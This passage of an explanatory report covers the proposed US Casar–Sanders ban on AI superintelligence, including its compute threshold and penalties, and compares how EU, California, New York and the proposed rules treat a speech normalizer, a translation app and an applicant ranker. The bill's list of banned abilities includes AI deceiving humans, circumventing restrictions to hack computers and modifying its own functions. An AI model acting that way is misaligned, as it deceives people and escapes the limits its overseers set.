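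The bill also bans systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five of these:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
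- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

A congresswoman's proposed ban on AI superintelligence would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying it, even for internal use. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

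The sponsors' announcement lists no exemption for narrow systems, but the bill would still not cover most of them, because they fall below the computing threshold and have none of the listed abilities. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs.

Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, letting them make their products more advanced is irresponsible. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported Sanders's bill, saying superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

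Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The best evidence for this comes from the sponsors, who said when they introduced the bill that current models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and can automate research to build smarter AI, two abilities on the bill's list. Tom's Guide says in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. This is compatible with the objection, because weaker chatbots may lack the leading models' abilities.

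Going by the reported wording, the critics seem to be right about the leading models, but the sponsors may not see this as a mistake. Casar said the bill would immediately halt dangerous abilities such as AI developing new AI in place of people, and the new department would supervise their removal from existing systems. Removing them could be difficult, because Jain and colleagues found that abilities apparently lost in fine-tuning often came back.

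Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were in committee in November 2026. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Landes reports, but President Trump, who can veto legislation, has resisted stronger oversight. Casar has suggested starting with a shorter bill against AI that repeatedly builds better AI.

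### Applying the four tests to three systems

| Test | Speech normalizer | Translation app using another company's model | Applicant ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: intended use | Not high-risk in an ordinary speech app | Not high-risk for ordinary use. In policing or asylum, depends on the exemption | High-risk from 2 December 2027, with no exemption because it profiles people |
| EU: generality of the model | No duties | Model duties fall on the supplier. The app company has transparency duties | No duties |
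| California and New York: model and developer size | Not covered | Covers only the supplier, if its model is large enough. The heaviest duties also depend on its revenue | Not covered |
| Proposed US ban: listed abilities | Not covered | The app company could break the law by deploying a model with a listed ability | Not covered |

The laws differ most on the translation app. An app for reading restaurant menus counts as harmless under the EU's high-risk rules, whatever model it contains. The proposed ban could make the same app illegal if its model can also hack computers, even if the surrounding code only uses the model to translate menus. Because the ban depends on what a model can do, limiting what the app lets it do might not help the company at all. That would discourage companies from using powerful general-purpose models for narrow tasks, but it would also remove a legal reason to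 build the limits well.

The applicant ranker has a fixed input, returns one number and needs no access to files or the network, so it is very well confined on the engineering measures discussed earlier. But it is the only one of the three that the EU's list clearly makes high-risk, because its output affects whether a person gets a job.

Suppose a woman applies to 20 employers, and each has a recruiter with an independent 20% chance of offering her an interview. The chance that all 20 reject her is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If all 20 instead buy the same ranker, and it deducts points for the two years she spent caring for a child, she may fall below the cut-off everywhere. Neither she nor any single employer would see anything wrong. The Act's recitals give similar reasons for listing recruitment, including its effect on people's livelihoods and the danger of repeating past discrimination.

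An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants changes the chatbot's intended purpose, and the Act then treats the employer as the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot falls in the same legal class as a narrow ranking model because both are used to rank applicants.

The normalizer's legal classification can also change with its design and use. If it consisted only of hand-written rules, it would not be an AI system under the Act. The neural version is an AI system, and in an ordinary speech app the main legal duty is to mark the synthetic audio. If a manufacturer put it into an infusion pump that reads doses aloud to nurses, an error that turned "2 mg" into "two grams" could endanger a patient. The normalizer could then be a safety component of a medical device, and high-risk from August 2028, even though its weights had not changed. Aircraft mostly come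 under separate rules, which EASA is still writing.

Some dangerous narrow models fall outside the laws already passed. The drug-design model that could propose toxic compounds in 2022 was neither general nor large, and designing molecules is not on the EU's list. Of the four tests, only the proposed ban's clause on chemical weapons seems likely to cover it.
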